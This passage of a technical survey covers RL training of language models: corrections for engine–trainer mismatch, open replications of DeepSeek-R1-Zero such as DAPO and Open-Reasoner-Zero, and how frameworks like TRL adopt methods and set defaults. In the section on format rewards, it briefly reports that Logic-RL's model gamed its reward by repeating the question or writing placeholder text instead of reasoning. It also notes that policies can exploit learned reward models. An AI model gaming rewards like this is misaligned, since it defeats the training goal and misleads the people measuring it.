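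Subtracting the group average in GRPO does not remove drift. Advantages sum to zero over a group, but the expected advantage is positive after a promising partial solution and negative after a mistake. Drift therefore appears at the points in a response that matter for learning.

Score centering subtracts the average gradient under the engine's probabilities. In the example, 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.4 and −0.6, and the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, or zero. For a response with advantage $A$, the loss at one token is

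$$L=-A\left(\log p(y_t)-\sum_{v\in H}\mathrm{sg}\left[q(v)-c\,p(v)\right]\log p(v)\right)$$

$H$ is the set of 128 tokens to which the engine assigns the highest probability, and $c$ is the engine's total probability for all other tokens divided by the trainer's. $\mathrm{sg}$ means the software treats the bracket as a constant. Storing full-vocabulary probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. With 128 tokens, training time stayed within 1 percent of the other methods'. However, Marek and Ryabinin used their own engine and did not measure the overhead in vLLM or SGLang.

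In one experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was trained on mathematics using rollout engines with progressively lower numerical precision. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent training accuracy. When the KV cache used 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and token truncation reached 51 percent. With an 8-bit integer engine and a 4-bit integer KV cache, score centering reached 30 percent, token truncation reached 12 percent, and every other method reached less than 5 percent.

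Score centering thus showed its clearest advantage with an engine that few teams would choose. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe because they could not afford long runs with a mild one. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. They expect drift to build up the same way over longer runs, but did not test this.

### How close corrections come to exact agreement

VeXact's developers also used it as a yardstick for corrections. In their GRPO setup with Qwen3-1.7B, they tested four corrections for vLLM. All four rejected whole responses when the total mismatch over their tokens exceeded a limit:

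$$\sum_t D(r_t)\le\tau$$

Here $D$ is one of the KL estimators, $k_1$ or $k_3$, and $r_t$ is a ratio of two probabilities. Rejection worked better when $r_t$ compared the trainer's old probability with the engine's than when it compared the current policy's probability with the engine's. The second ratio also includes changes from ordinary learning, which PPO's clipping already limits.

Adding token truncation brought the run closest to the one with VeXact. Truncation caps extreme ratios on single tokens, and rejection removes responses in which many small differences add up. The choice between $k_1$ and $k_3$ made little difference. So a correction can come close to the results of exact agreement, at least for one small model on mathematics. But the developers could compare their runs with VeXact, and a team without an exact engine has no such reference for choosing its limits. Rejection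 also discards responses that might have been useful.

### Numerical discrepancy and policy lag need different corrections

Li and colleagues separate the two parts of the mismatch by running the trainer once more with the engine's older weights. If $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability for a token and $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is its probability with those older weights, then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\mathrm{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

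Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.19 with the same weights, and the current policy gives it 0.30. The total ratio (0.30/0.20 = 1.5) is the product of a numerical factor (0.19/0.20 = 0.95) and a lag factor (0.30/0.19 ≈ 1.58).

Besides the 8-bit engine, their Countdown runs with Qwen3-0.6B included a stale 16-bit engine and a stale 8-bit engine. The table shows percent test accuracy after 40 steps. Accuracy was 8.2% before training and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

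| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Score centering performed as well as on-policy training when used with the 8-bit engine, but it did badly with the stale engine. The 8-bit engine's log-probabilities differed from the trainer's by about 0.02 per token throughout training, and removing the average effect of this discrepancy was enough. With the stale engine, the discrepancy grew a hundredfold because each update moved the trainer further from the engine.

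Suppose training has cut a bad token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05. A stale engine still samples the token half the time, and score centering keeps pushing it down at full strength. Importance sampling weights each of those samples by 0.1, so the token has about as much influence as it would in on-policy training.

Importance sampling began to fail on Qwen3-1.7B at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues' method, DLC, centers the numerical discrepancy, clips the lag ratio and sends new weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size falls that low. DLC prevented collapses on the larger model, but on the smaller one it scored 31.7 percent with the stale engine, no better than importance sampling with centering.

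These results come from two small models, one kind of puzzle and 40 training steps. Accuracy was measured on 64 test problems with eight responses each, so differences of a few points mean little, though the gap between 12.2 and 32.0 is too large to dismiss. The staleness was also extreme, because the engine was set to receive new weights every 64 steps and so kept its initial weights throughout a 40-step run without DLC. A typical asynchronous run has a lag of a few steps, and score centering might do much better there.

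### What the frameworks offer

By October 2026, six of the seven frameworks that Pan studied offered truncated importance sampling, six offered masked importance sampling, and five could replay the engine's expert choices. TRL turns on truncation by default when vLLM generates the rollouts, but NeMo RL 0.7.0 does not, so a user who moves a GRPO run from TRL to NeMo RL and keeps the defaults loses the correction. slime and verl also offer truncation, and verl's default cap is 2.

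In published reports, developers of very large models favor masking and replay. The Ring-1T team tried truncation and replaced it with IcePop. NVIDIA used masking for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and DeepSeek replayed expert choices for DeepSeek-V3.2, a method it calls Keep Routing. These reports don't show how the alternatives would have performed in the same runs.

### Exact agreement or correction?

The best argument for making the rollout engine and trainer agree, rather than correcting for their mismatch, is that users get the engine's version of the model, while a correction still optimizes the trainer's version. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap and attribute the lower scores of sequence masking to it, although slow learning could also explain those scores.

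Exact agreement rules out a low-precision engine unless the trainer uses the same arithmetic. It also cannot remove policy lag, so an asynchronous run with identical kernels on both sides may still need importance sampling.

For a mixture-of-experts model, replaying expert choices is a sensible first step because it removes about half the measured mismatch with a slowdown of under 4 percent. FP16 is worth trying when the model's gradients fit its range. Token truncation or masking adds little overhead to either. A slower exact engine is most useful for short diagnostic runs, which a team can use to check whether the mismatch is causing a collapse and to help set the limits for its corrections.

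## What did open replications of DeepSeek-R1-Zero show?

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a language model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, an approach researchers call zero RL. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model earned one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags. It learned to check its own work and try alternative approaches, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages.

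DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models, along with code for running them (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025, appendix). Xie, Gao and colleagues note in *Logic-RL* (2025) that DeepSeek did not release the training code or the dataset. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the model DeepScaleR, add that the exact recipe, hyperparameters and underlying systems were unavailable. Outside teams therefore had to rebuild the method in open frameworks.

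DeepSeek had also applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that anyone can download, and scored 47 percent on AIME 2024. This became the score that replications tried to match. Such scores are now dated, but they can still be used to compare the training recipes.

### Seven projects

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), online by 24 January 2025, trained small models on arithmetic puzzles. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same recipe to ten base models. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both beat DeepSeek's result for a 32-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to rebuild the whole R1 pipeline.

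Logic-RL's main run started from an instruction-tuned model, and DeepScaleR started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, so neither is zero RL in the strict sense. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its software as a heavily modified fork of verl.

| Project | Framework | Algorithm | Starting model | Training data | Compute | Result, percent | Released |
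|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | verl | – | Qwen2.5 models | Countdown puzzles | 2 GPUs in the example script | – | Code |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | verl | GRPO | Ten base models, 0.5 to 32 billion | About 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH | – | AIME 2024: 27.2 (Qwen2.5-32B) | Code, models and analysis tools, promised after review |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Built on OpenRLHF | PPO | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 32 billion | 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems | 1,200 steps for the largest model | AIME 2024: 48.1 (32 billion) | Code, settings, data, weights |
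| Logic-RL | – | Modified REINFORCE++ | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Under 5,000 logic puzzles | 3,600 steps | Logic puzzles: 89, up from 19 | – |
| Open-R1 | TRL | Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO | Variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, coding and science | – | Similar to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion model | Code, data, model, logs |
| DAPO | verl | Modified GRPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 mathematics problems | Half of DeepSeek's training steps | AIME 2024: 50 | Code, data |
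| DeepScaleR | Modified verl | GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics problems | 3,800 A100 hours, about $4,500 | AIME 2024: 43.1, up from 28.8 | Code, data, model, logs |

Open-R1 had the most ambitious plan. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists its three stages: copy DeepSeek's distilled models, reproduce R1-Zero, and then run the full pipeline. The model described in Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* belongs to the first stage. It was trained on existing reasoning traces, so it does not test whether RL alone is enough. Hugging Face still labeled the repository a work in progress in April 2026, about seven months after last changing the code.

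### DAPO: from 30 to 50 percent

The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 percent, 17 points below DeepSeek. They then added five changes, one on top of another:

| Set-up | AIME 2024, percent | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 |
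| + Token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 | – |

**Overlong filtering** leaves responses that hit the length limit out of the loss. Plain GRPO scored them as wrong answers, so the model could lose reward for sound reasoning that was just too long.

**Clip-higher** raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping therefore mostly restrains unlikely tokens, including those that would start a new line of reasoning. In the team's early runs, the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible tokens) fell quickly, and responses to the same prompt became nearly identical. The higher limit kept entropy up, but only because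 the team made 16 updates per batch, since clipping has no effect on the first update.

**Soft overlong punishment** reduces the reward gradually over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through that range, gets 0.5 instead of 1.

**Token-level loss** averages the loss over all tokens instead of averaging within each response first. It added only one point, but the team kept it because it made training more stable and response length grow more steadily.

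**Dynamic sampling** replaces prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, since these produce no gradient. If 40 percent of prompts are like this, a batch of 512 has only about 307 useful prompts, and the engine has to sample about 853 to fill the batch. The extra generation added little time in practice, because the longest responses already determined how long each round took, and the model needed fewer training steps.

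The ablation holds the framework, base model and dataset fixed, which makes it the most informative of the replication experiments. But the gain measured for each change depends on the order in which the changes were added. Dynamic sampling added eight points with the other four changes already in place, and it might have added more or less on its own. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at the exam, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers. The team gives only one score per set-up, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

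The team also used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer, because answer-checking programs often misread formulas. For example, if the original answer was $11-2\sqrt{6}$, it is written in the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$, and the new answer is $k+m+n$, which is 19. The plain GRPO run presumably used the same data, so the rewriting does not explain the rise from 30 to 50, but it may have helped the team pass DeepSeek.

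Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. Their ablation shows one way to close the gap with DeepSeek's results, but it cannot establish whether DeepSeek used the same techniques.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero: PPO without the usual additions

Open-Reasoner-Zero roughly matched DeepSeek's results with a different method. It used PPO with a value model, no KL penalty and a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the answer. It scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47.0, a lead of a third of one problem. It also led by 0.6 points on MATH500 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

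The most important setting was in generalized advantage estimation, which normally smooths the advantage with a factor $\lambda$ just below 1. At $\lambda=0.95$, the final reward reaches a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent, and the value model's estimates have to supply the rest of the signal. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave

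$$A_t=R-V(x,y_{<t})$$

which is the final reward minus the value model's estimate at that token. In Hu, Zhang and colleagues' tests, training rewards rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with $\lambda=1$, but rose slowly and fluctuated with 0.95. They also found that removing the KL penalty gave the best results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Open-Reasoner-Zero made only one policy update per batch, so PPO's clipping never took effect. This reduced PPO to a simple policy gradient with a baseline from a value model, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The two methods were therefore more similar than they might appear, and Open-Reasoner-Zero avoided the clipping problem that clip-higher was meant to fix.

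Open-Reasoner-Zero's claim to need a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps is harder to interpret. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both trained on 8,192 responses per round, but Open-Reasoner-Zero made one update per round while DAPO made 16. DAPO needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, counting each update as a step. If both teams compared themselves with the same DeepSeek run and counted its steps the same way, DAPO trained on about a third as many responses as Open-Reasoner-Zero, excluding those that dynamic sampling discarded. Neither paper reports GPU hours, which would show which run used less compute.

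### Algorithm, framework, data or base model?

Five results share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, but differ in almost everything else:

| Run | Framework | Algorithm | Problems | Responses per prompt | Updates per batch | AIME 2024, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | In-house | GRPO | – | – | – | 47.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | verl | GRPO, no division by response length | 8,000 | 8 | 4 | 27.2 |
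| DAPO's baseline | verl | GRPO, averaged within each response | 17,000 | 16 | 16 | 30 |
| DAPO | verl | GRPO with five changes | 17,000 | 16 | 16 | 50 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Built on OpenRLHF | PPO | 129,000 | 64 | 1 | 48.1 |

Even the two verl runs labeled GRPO used different losses. SimpleRL-Zoo kept verl's default, which does not divide by response length, while the DAPO baseline used GRPO's original averaging rule. SimpleRL-Zoo also limited training responses to 8,192 tokens.

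The table cannot show that PPO is better than GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero led SimpleRL-Zoo by 21 points at 32 billion parameters but by only 2.3 points at 7 billion (17.9 to 15.6), and it was trained on 16 times as many problems. In a separate test of data quantity, Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that training on 7,500 MATH problems soon stopped improving the score, while a set of 57,000 kept raising it. The extra data probably explains part of the 21-point lead, though longer training and longer responses may also have contributed.

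Two teams compared PPO and GRPO directly and ranked them differently. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both and got similar final scores, with GRPO slightly ahead. Xie and colleagues found that PPO was the most accurate on their logic puzzles, followed by REINFORCE++ and then GRPO, although PPO was much slower than REINFORCE++. The tasks, models and batch sizes differed, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general.

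The base model also matters. SimpleRL-Zoo used a similar recipe, and its final AIME 2024 scores were 27.2 percent with Qwen2.5-32B, 13.1 percent with Mistral-Small-24B and 0.2 percent with Llama-3.1-8B.

The way teams report scores also adds uncertainty. SimpleRL-Zoo's 32-billion-parameter model scored 36.7 percent in a single attempt at AIME 2024 and 27.2 percent on average over 32 attempts. That difference, about three problems, is larger than the gain from any single change in DAPO's ablation.

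### DeepScaleR in other frameworks

The framework's influence is easiest to study when a second team runs the same recipe elsewhere, and DeepScaleR is the best example. DeepScaleR estimated that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek's long contexts and about 8,000 steps would take at least 70,000 A100 hours. Starting from the distilled model and limiting context length early in training cut this to 3,800 hours. The limit was 8,000 tokens at first, 16,000 from step 1,040 and 24,000 from step 1,520.

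NVIDIA's *GRPO on DeepScaler* repeats the three stages in NeMo RL on one machine with eight GPUs. NVIDIA announced the reproduction with version 0.2.1 on 14 May 2025. The training reward reached 0.65 by step 400, and the AIME 2024 score eventually passed 40 percent. NVIDIA labels 40 percent as the score of OpenAI's o1, but Luo and colleagues report that score for the weaker o1-preview.

NVIDIA's rerun trained for 240, 290 and 50 steps in the three stages, so it moved to longer contexts much earlier than the original did. NVIDIA published a curve but no final score to compare with the original's 43.1. The configuration in its announcement lists the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B model and a limit of 512 tokens, but the run it describes used a different model and a far higher limit. The rerun therefore shows that the recipe works in NeMo RL, but not that NeMo RL and verl produce the same result from the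 same settings.

Other replications had similar success. AReaL (2025) followed the recipe in its own framework in February and reported passing o1-preview within 40 hours. The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce* lists 40.4 percent on AIME 2024 and an average of 56.4 percent over five benchmarks, compared with 43.1 and 57.0 for the original.

A gap of 2.7 points is less than one AIME problem and is weak evidence about the training. The original DeepScaleR weights scored 43.1 percent in their developers' test but 28.9 percent in the tests for *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*. Since scores for the same weights can differ by 14 points between evaluations, only a rerun that also keeps the evaluation the same can reveal a small effect of the framework.

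### What the training changed

The replications confirmed DeepSeek's central result that training a base model with simple answer checks can greatly improve its accuracy. The teams used different code, data and algorithms, and two of them reached DeepSeek's score for Qwen2.5-32B without using DeepSeek's code or data.

Skipping supervised fine-tuning before RL also improved results in one experiment. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data for different numbers of steps, then applied the same RL to each version. The best average over six benchmarks was 49.6 percent with no fine-tuning, 48.2 after 10 steps and 34.4 after 1,000. This comparison used only one model and one dataset, however. Xie and colleagues saw nearly identical training curves for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and the tuned version ended slightly ahead.

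DeepSeek's format reward was less essential. Open-Reasoner-Zero used no format reward, and its base models soon learned the format because answers outside the tags received no reward. Zeng and colleagues found that strict format rules held back models that were poor at following instructions. Logic-RL, however, needed strict rules because its model found ways to get the reward without reasoning, such as repeating the question or writing "thinking process here".

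The teams disagreed about whether reasoning appears suddenly, in what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Hu, Zhang and colleagues saw reward and response length jump together around step 680. Xie and colleagues saw reflective words become more common gradually and found some complex reasoning as early as step 10. The DAPO team saw almost no checking or reflection early in training on Qwen2.5-32B, while Zeng and colleagues found this behaviour in the same base model from the start.

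The findings disagree partly because the teams used different methods. The first two teams counted words such as "wait" and "recheck", and the DAPO team gave examples. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning and found that word counts missed much of it. By their measure, verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from nearly zero to about 50 percent of responses, so training can add behaviors that a base model rarely shows.

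A related dispute is whether RL adds ability or only makes good answers more frequent. *DeepSeekMath* had found that RL did not improve pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B, whose RL-trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model for every $k$ they tested, up to 128.

### Revisions since early 2025

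*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025), a survey of the replications, described the best design of the algorithm and the reward as still underexplored. Three months later, Yao and colleagues drew attention to a numerical mismatch between the rollout engine and the trainer. The losses published for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero do not correct for this mismatch, so it may have caused some of the instability that the early teams blamed on GRPO.

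The largest later test, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), applied zero RL to a trillion-parameter model, using Megatron for training and SGLang for generation. It corrects for the mismatch from the first step. It also caps the weight of tokens with extreme probability ratios but keeps every token's gradient, which addresses the same problem as clip-higher.

The DAPO team recommended a token-level loss because they had found that averaging within each response let long, low-quality text grow. Tang and colleagues began with a token-level loss to encourage longer reasoning, but responses grew out of control, and the extra length widened the gap between engine and trainer until training became unstable. They took the shortest correct solutions from this model, had it remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They then switched to averaging within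 each response.

The two findings are compatible. DAPO combined its token-level loss with a penalty for overlong responses, while Tang and colleagues' version summed token losses without dividing by length. The better rule may also change during a run, depending on whether responses are still too short or already too long.

*Ring-Zero* also brings back the KL penalty, which DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero had dropped, but only for the first stage. It includes a supervised stage that uses examples from the model itself. The "Zero" in its name means that no person wrote the reasoning, which is a looser standard than DeepSeek's.

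Tang and colleagues propose that each side of the debate over new abilities is right about a different phase of training. An early "discovery" phase extends the range of problems the model can solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase makes it more reliable within that range. Their trillion-parameter model learned from fewer samples and reached a higher performance ceiling than one with 104 billion parameters.

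Nearly all this work relies on problems with checkable answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) adds open-ended tasks, for which a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scores each answer from −5 to 5. This brings back the learned reward model, which the DAPO team had avoided because a policy can learn to exploit it.

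## Which published methods do frameworks adopt, and which defaults do users inherit?

An open framework added clip-higher, one of the five changes in the DAPO paper, one day after the paper appeared in March 2025. By October 2026, all seven frameworks in Pan's study offered it. But of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general method for RL training between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 (2.3 percent) had a method adopted by any of the seven.

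### How Pan measured adoption

Pan traced verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL through their commit histories, the dated records of every change to their code. A method counts as included once an implementation reaches a framework's main branch, the official current version of the code. Pan also recorded the tier of each inclusion, which determines what a user has to do to get the method:

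| Tier | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Default | Nothing |
| Conditional default | Turn on a related feature, such as generation with vLLM |
| Core option | Select the algorithm |
| Switch | Turn on a change to the main algorithm |
| Experimental | Use code outside the main path |
| Example recipe | Start from a separate example |

Frameworks use different names for the same method. For example, clip-higher is `clip_ratio_high` in verl and `epsilon_high` in TRL. Pan therefore mapped every option to a catalogue of 65 methods. A search of the code for paper identifiers then found nine methods that the mapping had missed.

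The 1,598 papers come from a pool of 6,939 whose titles or abstracts mention both language models and reinforcement learning. Pan called a method general if it was the paper's main contribution and was not limited to a single task. The reviewer checked 200 papers by hand and agreed with the label on 188. The labels are based on titles and abstracts, so they miss methods described only in the body of a model report, but Pan estimates that counting these would lower the rate only to 2.1 percent.

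We can't infer how widely a method is used from whether a framework includes it. An option can be available for years without anyone selecting it, and a laboratory can add a method to its private copy of a framework without any public record.

### More papers, a smaller share adopted

The number of papers grew much faster than the number of adopted methods. Researchers published 72 general methods in the first quarter of 2025 and 386 in the first quarter of 2026. Five from each quarter reached a framework within 180 days, so the share fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percent. When methods are counted by the quarter they reached a framework instead of the quarter they were published, the number rose from three in the first quarter of 2025 to ten in the fourth, so frameworks did adopt more methods as the supply grew.

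Frameworks adopt methods quickly when they adopt them at all. TRL added GSPO three days after its paper appeared, and four other frameworks added it within a week. Another 43 papers proposed general methods that month, but only two of those methods reached any of the seven frameworks. For adopted methods, the median delay between paper and adoption was 30 days. By comparison, scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, has a rule of thumb that an algorithm should be at least three years old and have at least 200 citations before it is added.

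Paper authors often do not add their own methods to frameworks. Methods in three or more frameworks account for 70 separate additions. Paper authors made six of these, and named outsiders made 40.

### Larger models and smaller changes

To see what adopted methods have in common, Pan compared 31 included papers from 2025 with 150 randomly chosen papers from the same quarters that no framework had included. The figures are percentages of the papers that reported each feature:

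| Feature | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters | 41 | 10 |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29 | 9 |
| Added a training stage, model or system component | 26 | 53 |
| Had an industry author | 90 | 64 |
| Named a training failure as the motivation | 84 | 70 |
| Released training code | 44 | 44 |

When papers from the companies behind the frameworks are excluded, 6 of 19 included papers had trained a large model, compared with 9 of 119 others. Favouritism by those companies therefore does not explain the gap in model size. However, the numbers are small and Pan's comparison is observational. Money, experienced staff and large experiments tend to go together, so the comparison cannot show that a bigger experiment would have got a rejected or ignored method into a framework.

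Frameworks included 10 of 187 general methods that change clipping, off-policy correction or loss aggregation, but only 4 of 554 that change how to sample rollouts or assign credit to tokens. These counts may overstate the difference, since users can often write their own sampling code outside the options that Pan tracked.

### Most methods never come up

Maintainers declined or redirected only 12 of the 1,561 general methods that no framework included. Pan searched 26,960 public discussions, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), and 1,500 of the methods were not cited in any of them. People had written pull requests for the methods in 25 papers and asked for those in another 15. Authors may also have approached maintainers in private chats, which Pan could not see.

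The table below shows how the four frameworks with the clearest differences handle proposals. "Maintainers" are people who had already merged somebody's code into the framework. The last four columns cover proposals for methods that none of the seven frameworks included.

| Framework | Recent methods added | Median days after publication | Successful pull requests opened by maintainers | Other proposals | Still open | Declined or redirected | Lapsed |
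|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 30 | 25 | 1 of 27 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| TRL | 24 | 35 | 13 of 23 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| NeMo RL | 14 | 167 | 2 of 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| slime | 11 | 64 | 6 of 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

verl takes most of its methods from outside contributors, often as recipes. It refused none of the 20 other proposals, but an automatic cleanup closed seven of them. TRL gives more explicit answers. It asks for tests, documentation and an entry in its index of papers, and it adds options to its main trainer only when it sees demand. slime accepts changes that automated tests or routine training runs can check, and sends other methods to separate repositories. NeMo RL's reviewers asked for training results in 8 of the 13 pull requests they merged.

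Çağatan and colleagues tested CFPO, a smooth alternative to clipping, in TRL and verl. TRL's maintainers declined it, citing tests and documentation. Pull requests to add it to verl and OpenRLHF were still open in October 2026, with no reply from a maintainer.

User requests are a weak basis for TRL's decisions. The most requested method across all seven frameworks was DAPO's dynamic sampling, with eight requests in 21 months. TRL is the only one of the seven for which Pan lists no version of dynamic sampling.

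### Do frameworks select for quality?

Frameworks may simply keep out weak methods, and a few cases fit this explanation. In June 2025, a NeMo RL developer added a corrected gradient for the KL penalty and then withdrew it because experiments showed no gain. The correction returned a year later as part of a bug fix and now applies to every NeMo RL run with a KL penalty. Developers of very large models also report using many of the methods that six or seven frameworks offer, although it is unclear who influenced whom.

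But maintainers can only judge methods that someone has shown them. Among the pull requests they reviewed, including training results made little visible difference to whether they merged the code. Results appeared in 26 of 88 merged pull requests (30%) and 9 of 28 unmerged ones (32%). The merged pull requests had been open for a median of 6.5 days, which leaves little time to reproduce a large training run.

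Another explanation is that frameworks favour small changes that well-funded groups can test. This fits the comparison better, but it is easy to overstate, since most included papers had not trained a model with 30 billion parameters and 22 of the 31 did more than adjust part of an existing loss. Small changes to a formula also did not mean less code to review, as the median pull request changed 88 lines for an adjusted coefficient and 80 for a new loss term. Large experiments may also be better evidence, since some failures, such as unstable expert routing, matter most in large models.

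Which methods frameworks adopt probably depends more on attention than on deliberate selection. Somebody has to notice a paper, decide it is worth implementing and write the code, and a large experiment by a well-known group makes that more likely. A method's absence from the frameworks is therefore weak evidence against it. Still, users may not be missing much, since in Li's comparison of 20 offline methods, none was significantly better than plain DPO.

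### How TRL's defaults changed

Only one of the 37 papers, DAPO, supplied an unconditional default. Defaults matter more than options because they reach people who never read the paper. Hugging Face's documentation shows how the settings of TRL's GRPO trainer changed:

| Setting | April 2025, around version 0.16.1 | Version 0.22.1 | June 2026, around version 1.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
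| Loss aggregation | Over tokens in each local batch | `dapo` | `dapo` |
| Sampling temperature | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tokens available for sampling | 50 most likely | All | All |
| Correction for mismatch with vLLM | None | None | Drops responses with a ratio above 3 |
| Maximum response length | 256 tokens | 256 tokens | 256 tokens |

TRL dropped **the KL penalty** from its GRPO defaults in two steps. On 18 February 2025, it merged a change by GitHub contributor ingambe (*GRPO*, 2025) that stopped the trainer from loading the reference model when β, the penalty's coefficient, was zero. Zero became the default on 30 May, according to Pan. The April documentation had warned that a zero coefficient might be numerically unstable in long runs, but the documentation for version 0.22.1 omitted the warning. To justify the new default, Hugging Face cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all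 of which trained on problems with checkable answers. Users who train against a learned reward model get the same default, although the penalty matters more for them.

**The token-level loss** replaced the average over each local batch as the default in August 2025. The setting is named `dapo`, but it changes only how the loss is averaged. It leaves out dynamic sampling, which contributed most in the DAPO paper's ablation.

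**The mismatch correction** arrived in version 0.23.0. Hugging Face's *Releases* describes it as truncated importance sampling with a cap of 2, on by default for anyone who generates with vLLM. By June 2026, the default had become sequence masking with a limit of 3. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.002, the original correction leaves the response almost unchanged, but the newer default discards it because the ratios multiply to about 7.4, above the limit. The June 2026 documentation still listed truncated importance sampling as the default, so a researcher who copied that description would have named the wrong method in their paper.

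TRL's defaults have apparently kept changing since v1.0. The correction to the KL estimate was off by default in June 2026, but Pan's October snapshot lists it as on whenever the user sets a KL coefficient above zero.

### One baseline, several algorithms

Suppose a researcher in April 2025 compared a new method without a KL penalty to "GRPO in TRL" with its default settings. The new method might have performed better only because the baseline had a penalty. If a second researcher ran the same script with TRL 0.22.1, neither method would have a penalty, and the advantage might disappear. The memory comparison could also change, because only the older baseline loads a reference model.

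The two baselines also sample text differently. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, one token has a probability of 10 percent and a single alternative has the other 90 percent. At 0.9, the model picks the first token only 8 percent of the time. The older version used 0.9, so it explored slightly less, and it also sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens.

Even the loss curves are hard to compare. The forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* discusses a run in which the KL divergence rose from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. With one update per batch, the positive and negative advantages nearly cancel in the reported loss, leaving mostly the KL term, which is only about 0.00002 at a coefficient of 0.04. With the newer default, the curve would not show even this small rise, though the policy could be learning just as well.

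Unsloth, which is built on TRL, changes some of TRL's settings. Its *Advanced RL Documentation* lists the same KL coefficient of zero as TRL, but *Do not force set beta to 0 for DAPO* (Datta0, 2025) shows that Unsloth excludes unfinished responses from the loss and raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 for DAPO. Unsloth had also forced the KL coefficient to zero, but after Datta0's change it only warned users who chose another value. Open-instruct instead applies a fixed KL coefficient of 0.05, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*.

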